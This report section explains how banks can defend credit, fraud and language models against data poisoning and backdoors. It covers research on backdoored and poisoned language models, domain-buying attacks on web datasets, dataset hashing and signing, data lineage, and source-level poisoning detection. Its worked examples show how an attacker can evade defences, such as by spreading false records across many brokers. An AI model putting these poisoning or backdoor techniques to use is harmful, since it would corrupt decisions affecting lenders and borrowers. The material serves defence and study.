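Goldwasser and colleagues discuss protections against a dishonest trainer that do not require finding the backdoor. The vendor could prove that it ran an agreed training program using random numbers the bank supplied or could verify. But producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the method works poorly if the bank is also paying for the vendor's expertise in designing the program. Further training by the bank may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can be made to survive it.

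The bank could also add random noise to each application before the model scores it. Rounding the loan amount to the nearest €500 would similarly erase any signal in the last digits. But the bank has to guess how large the vendor's changes are. A vendor that knows about the rounding can put the signal in another field, and enough noise to erase every possible signal could make the model useless.

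### What a bank can do without the vendor's data

A contract can give the bank information and time, though it can't reveal a backdoor. The bank could ask the vendor to describe its text sources and filters, report any poisoning it discovers, and announce new versions early enough for the bank to test them. It could also ask to keep using the old version until those tests are finished. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor, but it can still keep its fine-tuning data and tests in a form that works with other vendors' models so that it can switch.

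For important decisions, the bank could run models from two vendors and have staff examine the cases where the models disagree. This would expose a backdoor that only one model has. But if both vendors collected the same poisoned web pages, the models could make the same mistake.

Ordinary accuracy tests do little to reveal backdoors. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Alber and colleagues also found that their poisoned medical models matched clean ones on the usual benchmarks.

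A bank can learn more by comparing a model's ratings of two texts that differ in one respect. The rating of a news story should usually stay the same if only the company's name changes, but it should change if a profit becomes a loss. Even unpoisoned models can do badly on such tests. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a test of FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text, on 317 sentences. FinBERT kept its original rating in 90.85% of cases when the researchers reversed a sentence's financial meaning.

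A poor result therefore doesn't prove poisoning. A sudden drop in performance from the old version to the new one, or errors clustered around one company, would be more suspicious. The bank can include the names of its largest borrowers and most heavily traded shares in the tests, but it can't try every possible trigger phrase.

Questioning the model directly has similar limits. When Draganov and colleagues asked models about their preferences, a reviewing model found something wrong in 100% of tests on models whose bias needed no trigger, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The method did substantially worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

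The bank has the most control over its own fine-tuning set. It can record who supplied each document, limit how many come from any one customer or outside author, and have staff read a random sample. A limit per author makes sense because a small number of examples can be enough to poison a model. However, no experiment has established a safe number, and one person may write under several names. Staff can also compare word counts with those in an older, trusted collection before each round of fine-tuning. Signing the files does not help if a customer's message was already poisoned when it arrived.

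The bank could limit the last round of training to documents that staff have checked. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* proposes further fine-tuning on a small clean set as a defence, and clean training weakened the English-to-German backdoor. But the computer agents kept their backdoor through several stages of clean training, so the bank should still test the model afterwards.

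Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect than to guarantee clean data. A bank could let a model read invoices and draft payments, for example, but give it no means of sending money without an employee's approval.

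## Hashes and signatures for datasets: the 2025 joint government guidance

Unlike a filter, an integrity check can catch an altered record that looks ordinary, because it tests only whether the data has changed. Such checks are central to *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory, and its intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure, which in the United States covers banks.

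### What the agencies ask for at each stage

The agencies divide a model's life into six stages, which they take from the US standards agency NIST.

| Stage | What the agencies ask for | Main use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Security and privacy measures from the start, and an analysis of likely threats | Shows who could write to the data |
| Collect and process data | Checks on integrity and authenticity, encryption, access controls, secure transfer | Keeps altered records out |
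| Build and use the model | Protection against tampering, a secure training environment | Prevents changes between storage and training |
| Verify and validate | Security tests, adversarial tests, checks on data integrity | May expose a poisoned model before release |
| Deploy and use | Strict access controls, secure storage, monitoring for odd behaviour | Protects records that later training will use |
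| Operate and monitor | Repeated risk assessments, audits, secure deletion, plans for incidents | Helps staff find damage and recover |

The agencies want firms to repeat the "verify and validate" stage whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. A firm that retrains its fraud model every evening would therefore need to repeat the stage each time.

The guidance also lists ten general practices. The four most directly relevant to poisoning are recording where data came from, hashing it, signing it, and controlling who can alter it. Encryption and secure deletion mainly keep data secret, which does little to stop a customer from submitting a false record.

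Some of the other advice fits badly with the experiments described earlier. The agencies recommend removing statistically unusual records, but the false transfers in the Milan simulation looked ordinary. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but extra clean text gave little protection in the 250-document experiment. They also consider gradual changes in a model's performance more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, so anyone following this advice could mistake slow poisoning for drift.

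As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have revised the guidance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on AI supply chains (2025) is the nearest thing to a successor, but it refers readers to separate advice on data security and does not replace the 2025 guidance. The centre updated this advice in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. According to its list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the update added a section on quarantine. Firms should hold outside data on an isolated system and test it before moving it to their own.

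The Australian document also says joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. If this refers to the 2025 guidance, the evidence is weak, because that guidance describes poisoning methods but identifies no incident.

### One changed digit in a credit bureau's file

Suppose a credit bureau sends a lender a file of 8,000 records every night, and the lender trains a credit model on them. One night, an intruder on a file-transfer server changes one borrower's debt from €41,300 to €11,300. The new figure is plausible, so a filter would probably keep it.

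A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the slightest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The agencies also mention checksums, but simple checksums are only good for catching accidental changes, since an attacker can easily alter a file without changing its checksum.

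A hash that travels with the file offers little protection by itself, because the intruder can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem:

1. The bureau creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the lender the public key in advance.
2. The bureau computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature.
3. The lender computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

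If the file has changed, the third step fails, and the intruder can't make a new signature without the private key. The agencies recommend signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in older schemes such as RSA.

A single hash of the whole file reveals that something has changed, but not where. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented, can locate the change. The bureau splits the file into eight blocks of 1,000 records and hashes each block. It joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes, then does the same again to get two, and finally one, the root. If *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two hashes end to end, then

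*h*₅₆ = *H*(*h*₅ ‖ *h*₆), *h*₅₆₇₈ = *H*(*h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈), root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈).

The bureau signs the root together with the date, so that nobody can pass off an old file as tonight's.

The signature on the root is genuine, but the lender gets a different root when it builds its own tree from the altered file, so its loading program rejects the file. The lender then asks the bureau for the two hashes just below the root, compares them with its own, and repeats this below whichever hash differs.

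| Step | Hashes compared | Which differs | Records still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks 1–4 and blocks 5–8 | Blocks 5–8 | 4,001–8,000 |
| 2 | Blocks 5–6 and blocks 7–8 | Blocks 5–6 | 4,001–6,000 |
| 3 | Block 5 and block 6 | Block 6 | 5,001–6,000 |

An intruder can't misdirect this search with false hashes, because each pair must hash to a value the lender has already verified. The bureau sends block 6 again, the roots now match, and the lender loads the file. For eight records or eight blocks, a plain signed list of hashes would work just as well. The tree is more useful for large files. With 8 million records in blocks of 1,000, the search takes 13 steps.

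The tree can also prove later that a particular record was in the file. If the record is in block 6, an auditor who has the signed root can recompute it from that block and three hashes (*h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄), without seeing the other 7,000 records.

The lender has to run the check before its own software processes the file, because even reformatting the dates changes the hashes. The agencies therefore ask whoever revises data to sign the new version. The history of these revisions is part of data lineage.

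Refusing a file usually does little harm for a credit model, since the lender can keep using yesterday's model for another day. The agencies recommend that staff abort training and audit the whole database if a stored database fails its check at the start of a training run.

### Append-only logs

Hashes can also protect the history of a database. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of changes, to which staff can add entries but in which they can't alter or delete old ones unnoticed. A simple way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry:

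*e*ₖ = *H*(*e*ₖ₋₁ ‖ change *k*).

If a log has 100 entries and someone alters the 40th, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the 41st. An administrator with full control of the log could recompute every hash from the 40th onwards, and the log would look consistent again. The bank can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an external auditor, who doesn't need to see the data.

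The agencies accept that firms may need to delete old material. A bank could put only the hashes of its records in the log and keep the records elsewhere. It could then delete a customer's data without breaking the chain.

Such a log would stop the culprit from erasing evidence of the insurer's 15 flipped fraud labels, but not from flipping them.

### Web datasets made of links

The agencies' advice on hashing web data draws on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied large image datasets. Many of these datasets contain only links and captions, because distributing the images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the curators made the list. Some web domains expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the old addresses.

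At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million pictures, for $60 a year. In a test on the researchers' own copy, replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers did not alter any public data, and they found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

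Hashes stop this attack if the curators publish one for each picture and users discard every download that doesn't match. A domain's new owner can't make a different picture with the original's hash. But LAION-5B, a larger collection, came with hashes of the links and captions, which stay the same when someone swaps the picture. Two older collections did include picture hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each checked them. The curators of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

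A strict hash check can produce many false alarms. The researchers had the original files of a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, which can happen when a website simply resizes or recompresses a picture. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the pictures that were still available. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

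A bank that collects news articles or company filings can largely avoid this problem by saving a copy of each page when it first checks it and training on that copy. A bureau's nightly file isn't supposed to change after signing, so a failed check of that file is much more informative.

Hashes don't help when the official copy is already poisoned. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles before volunteers reversed them. A matching hash would only confirm that the user had the poisoned snapshot. The researchers suggest a delay before edits enter the snapshot. Waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The waiting period before a card payment counts as genuine works similarly.

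### Signed but false

A signature proves who sent a file and that the file is unchanged, but not that its contents are true. Suppose a dishonest finance company reports to the bureau that 50 invented borrowers have repaid their loans. The bureau accepts the entries, includes them in the nightly file and signs it. The lender's hashes match, the signature is valid, and the false records go into the training data. A signature would not have stopped the thief in the Milan simulation either.

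The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that, in software, a stored hash likewise shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was the right file. Signing tools can add evidence of where a file came from, but even a file of credit data from the right sender may contain lies.

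The agencies also recommend that firms inspect a dataset before accepting and signing it, and consider asking suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certificate considerably, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned records can sign it honestly.

Examining how the supplier works may be more useful. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends "know your supplier" checks on the security practices of everyone in the chain. A lender could ask the bureau who can add entries and what evidence they must provide. It could also ask that each entry carry the identity, and ideally the signature, of the company that first reported it. This wouldn't keep out the 50 invented borrowers, but once the lender had exposed one, it could quickly find the other 49.

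### Stolen keys and insiders

Someone who steals the bureau's private key can sign a false file that passes every check. Similarly, a software release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

One response is to replace long-lived keys with credentials that expire quickly. Sigstore, a signing service for software, ties signatures to a person's or program's login and issues short-lived certificates. But this protection depends on the software that enforces the time limit. *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw the security company Chainguard found in Sigstore that let an attacker with a single stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

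The bureau can reduce the risk by keeping its key in a hardware device that signs files without revealing the key. It can also publish the root of every file it signs in an append-only log. If a root appears that the bureau doesn't recognise, someone else is using its key. After a theft, the log would also help lenders tell which files were signed before the key was stolen. Carlini and colleagues propose a similar public log for web datasets, so that a compromised curator can't give different users different versions unnoticed.

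An insider can get false data signed without stealing anything. A bureau employee who can edit records before the nightly signing can falsify some of them, and they will be signed with the rest. A claims handler can flip a label and sign the change. That signature identifies the culprit unless the handler used a colleague's account.

### Signing in practice

Signing is more developed for finished models than for training data. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, introduced a common format for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The publisher hashes each of a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A user can then see which file has changed without needing a hash tree.

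The chipmaker NVIDIA signs all the models in its NGC catalogue this way. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, reports a prototype integration with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental. Speakers at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, showed how to extend the format to datasets, so that one manifest covers a model, its training data and related files.

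These organisations publish or distribute models, so their use of signatures doesn't show how many banks verify signatures or how many sign their own training data. A bank that downloads a signed model can check that its files match the ones the vendor released, but this check won't detect a backdoor the vendor put in them.

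## Data lineage under the Basel rules and the Citigroup penalties

If a credit bureau signs a file that already contains false records, the file passes the lender's integrity checks and the records spread into the lender's tables, features and models. Once somebody discovers the problem, the lender needs data lineage to find where the records went. Large banks also need lineage because regulators have pressed them since 2013 to trace the figures they use to measure risk.

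### What BCBS 239 asks for

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards that national regulators apply to their banks. In January 2013 it issued *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, which the industry calls BCBS 239 after its document number. It contains fourteen principles, eleven for banks and three for supervisors. They grew out of the financial crisis that began in 2007, when many banks could not add up their exposures fully, quickly and accurately. A bank whose largest borrower is about to fail needs to know at once how much that borrower owes across all the bank's branches and subsidiaries.

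The principles for banks cover governance, computer systems, and the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of data and reports. Under the principle on data architecture, a banking group should have shared definitions across the group, descriptions of what each dataset contains, and consistent identifiers for customers and accounts.

These demands imply data lineage. Suppose a bank reports lending €4.2 billion to builders. To check the figure, someone must find the loan tables behind it, the exchange rates, and the rule for deciding which companies count as builders. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an error in the total comes from an incorrect loan record or an incorrect calculation. The Basel Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) describes lineage as a part of BCBS 239 that banks still find challenging.

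The largest banks were supposed to comply by early 2016. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives the latest official count, using data from June 2022. Only two of 31 global banks fully complied with every principle, and no principle was fully met by all 31. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage. However, most ratings were at least "largely compliant", meaning only minor work remained.

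Three banks complied fully with BCBS 239 at the end of 2017, according to *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, but none did in the assessment that the Basel Committee published in 2020. The Committee suggests that stricter inspections may explain some of the apparent decline. The 2026 newsletter gives no new ratings. The European Central Bank has threatened banks with "escalation measures" if they don't improve, as Kutler (2026) reports in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*.

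BCBS 239 is about risk reports, not training data, so a bank could satisfy it and still have no record of which payments trained its fraud model. However, many banks have extended its principles to other data. A bank that already traces its loans from source to risk report can reuse much of that work for a credit model.

### Citigroup's data problems

Citigroup is the best-known case of regulators penalising a large bank over its data. On 7 October 2020 the Federal Reserve issued a consent order, which a bank agrees to without a trial, against Citigroup. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued another against Citigroup's main bank, Citibank. According to Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2020), the orders required plans to improve risk management, compliance, data quality and internal controls. Citibank also paid a $400 million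 penalty.

In July 2024 the OCC fined Citibank $75 million and the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $60.6 million because the repairs were going too slowly. The Federal Reserve specifically criticised Citigroup's slow progress on data quality. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) restates the 2020 findings of deficiencies in data governance, risk management and internal controls, which the OCC considered unsafe or unsound. The OCC also amended its 2020 order to require a quarterly check that Citibank was devoting enough resources to the repairs.

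The OCC ended that amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force. American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* describes this as a sign that regulators were satisfied with some of the work. Ending the amendment is weak evidence about the data, because the OCC (2025) says it may end an order when a bank has complied, when the remaining requirements are outdated, or when it has moved them into a new order.

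As of early December 2026, both 2020 orders remain in force. In October, PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Citigroup hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 and then have the orders lifted. In December, the regulators reportedly told the bank that it must first make more progress on its risk and control systems, according to PYMNTS's *US Regulators Keep Citi Under Consent Orders Due to Data Reporting Issues* (2026).

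A new error came to light between those two reports. Citigroup had recorded some trades wrongly and understated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion, according to a Reuters report that Butcher summarises in *This could be good news for Citi people*. Regulators use risk-weighted assets, which count risky assets more heavily than safe ones, to decide how much capital a bank must hold. Citigroup told Reuters that it had put more capital into the unit, which had met the legal minimum throughout.

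The regulators penalized Citigroup for failures of data quality and control, and did not accuse anyone of corrupting its data on purpose. The case is still relevant to poisoning because a bank that struggles to trace its own mistakes would have at least as much trouble tracing false records that someone had tried to hide.

### How banks build a lineage graph

Lineage software stores the history of data as a graph. The points are datasets, models and jobs (the programs that read and write data), and arrows lead from each input to whatever uses it. Staff who find a bad file follow the arrows forward to see everything it may have affected. Staff who find a strange result follow them backward to see everything that may have caused it. If several results look wrong and there is probably a single cause, the suspects are the sources they share:

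suspects = *A*(*r*₁) ∩ *A*(*r*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*r*ₖ),

where *A*(*r*) is the set of all datasets and jobs upstream of result *r*.

The graph can be more or less detailed:

| Level | What the graph records | What it can tell a lender about a bad bureau file |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Which tables each job reads and writes | Every model that uses any bureau data |
| Column | Which columns feed each new column | Only the models that use the bad column |
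| Record | Which source records produced each new record | Which applicants had false values |

Record-level lineage helps less once a model has been trained, because every decision depends on all the training records. It can show that an applicant's data was correct, but not that the model used to assess the applicant was sound.

Banks can capture lineage automatically or have staff write it down. One automatic method uses software to read each job's code. If a database query divides the column "debt" by the column "income" and stores the result as "debt ratio", the software draws arrows from the first two columns to the new one. Another method logs what happens when jobs run. Under the open standard OpenLineage, for example, each job sends messages when it starts and finishes, listing the datasets it read and wrote. Such a log can show which version of a file a job used on a given night,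 which the code alone can't.

Neither method records the changes when an analyst exports a table to a spreadsheet, corrects some figures and uploads it again. Staff have to document such steps by hand, and their descriptions go out of date when someone changes the process and forgets to update them. Someone altering data maliciously would also leave the step out. A bank can reduce this gap by letting only registered jobs write to training tables, so that any spreadsheet upload is recorded.

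A lineage graph shows what a bad file affected, but the bank also needs old versions of the data to repair the damage. Saving a full copy every day is expensive. For a table of 10 million records, a year of copies would hold 3.65 billion records. If only 1% of the table changes each day, storing one full copy and then the daily changes takes about 46 million. Table formats such as Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg avoid most of the copying in a similar way, and they let staff read a table as it stood on an earlier date.

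Keeping old versions of training data can also conflict with data protection rules. Crisanto and colleagues explain that these rules generally require firms to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it. A bank therefore can't keep every snapshot forever, and it may be unable to rebuild a model after deleting the snapshot used to train it.

### A bureau feed corrupted for a week

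Suppose a lender receives a file from a credit bureau each morning. The files from 3 to 9 March record missed payments that never happened. The error arose before the bureau signed the files, so every signature is valid. The bureau discovers the error on 20 March and tells the lender which column and which borrowers it affected.

The lender uses the "missed payments" column to calculate features for new applicants and to label old loans. It labels a loan "defaulted" once the bureau reports three missed payments, and the label stays even if a later file no longer shows them. The lender retrains its credit model early every Sunday, here 1, 8 and 15 March, and starts using the new version the same day. The lender decides 200 applications a day, including weekends.

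Following the arrows forward from the seven files gives this result:

| Part of the system | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Current missed payments, 3–9 March; most missed payments in the past 30 days, 3 March–7 April | Ratio of debt to income |
| Labels | Loans newly marked "defaulted" on 3–9 March | Labels set earlier |
| Models | Credit model versions of 8 and 15 March | Version of 1 March; a separate model that looks for forged payslips |
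| Loan decisions | 3–20 March | 1–2 March |

The 30-day feature would remain wrong until 7 April if nobody intervened, because the last bad file stays within its window until then. A lender that waited for good files to arrive would leave both this feature and the false labels uncorrected.

All 3,600 decisions from 3 to 20 March are in doubt. From 3 to 7 March, the model was sound but some applicants' data was false. Record-level lineage can narrow these 1,000 decisions to, say, the 40 that concerned borrowers on the bureau's list. From 8 March onwards, the model had been trained on false labels, so the lender has to recheck all 2,600 decisions, which brings the total to recheck to 2,640.

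The lender can then repair the system in this order:

1. It stops using the 15 March model and returns to the 1 March version, the last one trained on clean data. It also removes the false values from the 30-day feature, because the old model would otherwise still read them.
2. It restores the label and feature tables from the 2 March snapshot.
3. It asks the bureau for corrected files for 3 to 9 March and reruns every job in date order up to 20 March. This keeps the good data that arrived after 9 March.
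4. It trains a new model on the rebuilt tables and tests it on a trusted set.
5. It scores the 2,640 applications again with correct data and has staff review those whose outcome changes.

Even after the lender has removed every false record, the bad week leaves a small gap in the training data. An applicant whom the lender wrongly rejected on 12 March may have borrowed elsewhere, so the lender will never learn whether that person would have repaid.

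The graph also can't show when the corruption began. If the bureau has the date wrong and the first bad file arrived on 24 February, the 1 March model and the 2 March snapshot are contaminated too. So the lender should keep older snapshots and compare several model versions on its trusted set before relying on one. If nobody had noticed the false payments, the lender would have had no reason to consult the graph.

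### Using lineage to detect bad sources

Most uses of lineage begin after somebody has found a problem. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use it to look for the problem. Their method rests on the idea that an attacker usually controls some sources but not all of them. In card fraud, for example, an attacker may be able to misreport a payment's details and label but can't change which account it belongs to. The method has four steps:

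1. Group the untrusted records by source, such as account, device or broker.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all of them except one source's.
3. Test both models on a trusted set.
4. If the model without that source does better, remove the source permanently. Then repeat the comparison for the next source.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests the effect of each record separately. One false record among thousands barely changes a model, so its effect is hard to measure. Testing a whole source measures the combined effect of its records and takes far less computing. A lender with 50,000 loans from 40 brokers would need about 40 extra training runs instead of at least 50,000.

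Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated devices that sent records to a central model. Each device's records were either all poisoned or all good. The researchers used two known attacks on support vector machines, one on artificial data with two features and the other on pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 4.

In the first experiment, with two of twelve devices compromised, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. The defence needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and with 280 it performed almost as well as a model trained only on good data. On the digits, 90 trusted records helped a great deal, but the normal training set contained only 120. A bank with nearly as many checked records as unchecked ones might do just as well training only on the checked ones.

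The next table gives average accuracy on the artificial data when each device sent 50 records. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Grouping by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
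| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The method helped most when many devices were compromised. With only 10% compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because it sometimes removed uncompromised devices. That is the most worrying result for a bank, which would expect few of its sources to be compromised. Some of the variation in the results is also hard to explain, such as the jump at 50%. With 100 records per device, neither method helped once half the devices were compromised.

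The method removes a source after even a slight drop in performance, so a source can look harmful by chance. A lender could first remove random groups of loans of the same size to see how much the results vary, then investigate only the brokers whose effect is clearly larger than that variation. Staff should look at a broker's loans before dropping it. A broker that serves farmers may seem harmful only because the trusted set contains hardly any farmers.

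Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for firms with no trusted set. They split each source's records at random between a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, they leave its records out of both halves so that it can't influence its own assessment. Without lineage, a firm wouldn't know which evaluation records to leave out. In a small simulation with one bad source, removing the poison only from the training half appeared to reduce accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned evaluation records now counted as errors. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. They left a fuller test of this version for later work.

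#### Poison spread over many sources

The method works only if a single source has a noticeable effect, so an attacker can defeat it by spreading false records thinly across many sources. Suppose 120 of a lender's 1,000 genuine past loans to newly opened shops (12%) ended in default. The lender earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €900 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10%. A simple model approves such loans only if the default rate in the training data is below 10%, so it rejects them. If an attacker adds 300 invented loans, all marked "repaid", the rate falls to 120 out of 1,300, or 9.2%, and the model starts approving loans to new shops.

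The lender's trusted set contains 200 checked loans of this kind, including 24 defaults. Approving them all would lose €4,000, while rejecting them all would lose nothing. If one broker supplied the 300 false loans, removing that broker's loans brings the default rate back to 12%. The new model rejects the loans, its result on the trusted set improves by €4,000, and the lender drops the broker.

If thirty brokers supplied ten false loans each, removing any one broker would leave a rate of 120 out of 1,290, or 9.3%. The model would still approve the loans, so every broker would pass. The lender would have to remove at least ten of the thirty to change the result. The thief in the Milan simulation spread false transfers in much the same way, with only a few in each of thirty accounts.

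Better lineage can help here if it reveals what the sources have in common. The thirty brokers might share an owner, a bank account or an internet address, and the lender can group records by any of these. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest combining several details of this kind but did not test sources that work together. Thirty brokers with no recorded connection would still pass the check.

The choice of test score also matters. Baracaldo and colleagues measured accuracy, though they say other measures would work in principle. In the example, a model that approves all 200 trusted loans classifies 176 of them correctly, while one that rejects them all classifies only 24 correctly. A lender that compared accuracy would keep the dishonest broker even if that broker had supplied all 300 false loans. A trusted set with few cases of the kind an attacker targets would also miss most of the damage.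 Baracaldo and colleagues tested only attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy.

The experiments also assume that nobody can falsify the record of sources. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes using cryptography to establish who produced the training data and what happened to it. This would make it harder to falsify the data's origin.

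### What supervisors expect, and what vendors leave out

Supervisors have mostly extended existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. According to Crisanto and colleagues, BCBS 239 is a key reference for how banks should manage AI data, alongside guidance on model risk, cyber security and outsourcing. Most of this guidance describes good practice and leaves the details to each bank.

Some financial rules and guidance address data lineage directly. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models says that data for credit risk models should be traceable. In the United Kingdom, a forum run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority suggested lineage templates that show where data came from and how it moved through the firm. China's financial regulator requires banks and insurers to verify that outside data sources are authentic and legal. Singapore's regulator applies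 its good practices for data management to AI data too. The EU's legal duties on credit scoring go further and come from a separate law, the AI Act.

Crisanto and colleagues point out that financial firms typically rely on models from large technology companies, which limits what they can learn about the training data. A bank's lineage graph for such a model therefore begins with the finished product and omits the web pages and documents used to train it.

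Even an incomplete lineage graph is useful for tracing forward. A bank can record the version of each vendor model, the date it began using it, the documents it added in fine-tuning and the decisions that depended on the fine-tuned model. If the vendor later announces that one version was poisoned, the bank can find every affected decision without seeing the vendor's data. But it can't trace backward through the graph to find the poisoned data, as it might with its own loan records.

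Crisanto and colleagues suggest that supervisors ask for more thorough checks on vendors, contracts that hold vendors accountable, and more openness about lineage. Supervisors may be better placed than a small bank to insist on such terms, especially in the EU, where they have designated 19 technology providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector. However, even a complete list of a language model's sources would be too long for a bank to check, and it wouldn't show whether any particular page was poisoned.

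### Costs and benefits

Banks complain that lineage is slow and expensive to build. In discussions with the Basel Committee, they cited old systems, scattered data, the difficulty of finding suitable software, and the work of keeping records current as systems change. International banks also face different requirements in different countries.

Supervisors accept much of this but also blame management. The Basel Committee found in 2023 that many banks' programmes had too little money, too narrow a scope and too little attention from directors. The consultancy EY, which Kutler quotes, thinks many banks "have taken shortcuts where possible". Postponing the work for ten years also makes it harder, because the bank keeps adding systems that nobody has mapped.

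Citigroup hired 5,500 technology workers in 2021 and raised its technology spending by 10% to about $10 billion, according to figures cited by Banking Dive. These totals cover all its technology, so they are a poor guide to what data lineage alone would cost a bank, and an even poorer guide to what a small lender would pay.

The benefit against poisoning is easier to estimate for a single incident. In the bureau example, record-level lineage spared the lender 960 reviews. If each takes 20 minutes, that saves 320 hours of work, which might not justify a detailed system that the lender needs once in several years. Table-level and column-level lineage helped more, because they identified the affected models and the right snapshot. Without them, the lender might have kept using a contaminated model or retrained on contaminated labels.

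The risk of poisoning alone would probably not justify tracing every record in a bank, but lineage also helps with ordinary errors, which are far more common, and with the risk reports that regulators already require. In a survey cited by Crisanto and colleagues, 79% of financial institutions called data quality a key barrier to putting AI into use. A bank might sensibly map all tables, trace columns for the models that approve loans or block payments, and store the source of each external record. Storing a broker's or customer's identifier with every record adds little overhead and is all the lineage that the method of Baracaldo and colleagues needs.

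Automation may lower the cost of maintaining lineage. Banks told the Basel Committee that AI could help them find data flows and keep lineage up to date, although the 2026 newsletter describes the use of such technology for risk data as still at an early stage. Staff would have to check the results, because a recall could miss a contaminated model if an arrow were missing from the graph.

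## Classifying sensitive data: the FS-ISAC guidance

Lineage shows a bank where a file went. To decide who may read or change the file, banks sort their data into classes and set rules for each. FS-ISAC, a non-profit through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, gives advice on this in *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025). FS-ISAC (2025) says its members represent $100 trillion in assets.

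The guide is about generative AI, which needs more free text, such as market reports and recorded customer calls, than older models do. Most of its advice also applies to fraud and credit models.

### The eight steps

1. Consider the risks. A data steward in each business line can approve, pause or refuse the use of a dataset.
2. Select data for a stated purpose.
3. Keep an inventory of data lineage.
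4. Control who can reach the training data, the model's settings and its answers.
5. Protect customers' data, for example by encrypting it or removing names.
6. Plan tests, using reference data that no generative model produced. Staff can repeat these tests on later versions to look for drift, bias or poisoning.
7. Keep up with the known weaknesses of models.
8. Find out how vendors store and use the firm's data.

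Most of the guidance is meant to prevent leaks. It mentions poisoning only briefly, as something to test for and as one item in a list of weaknesses.

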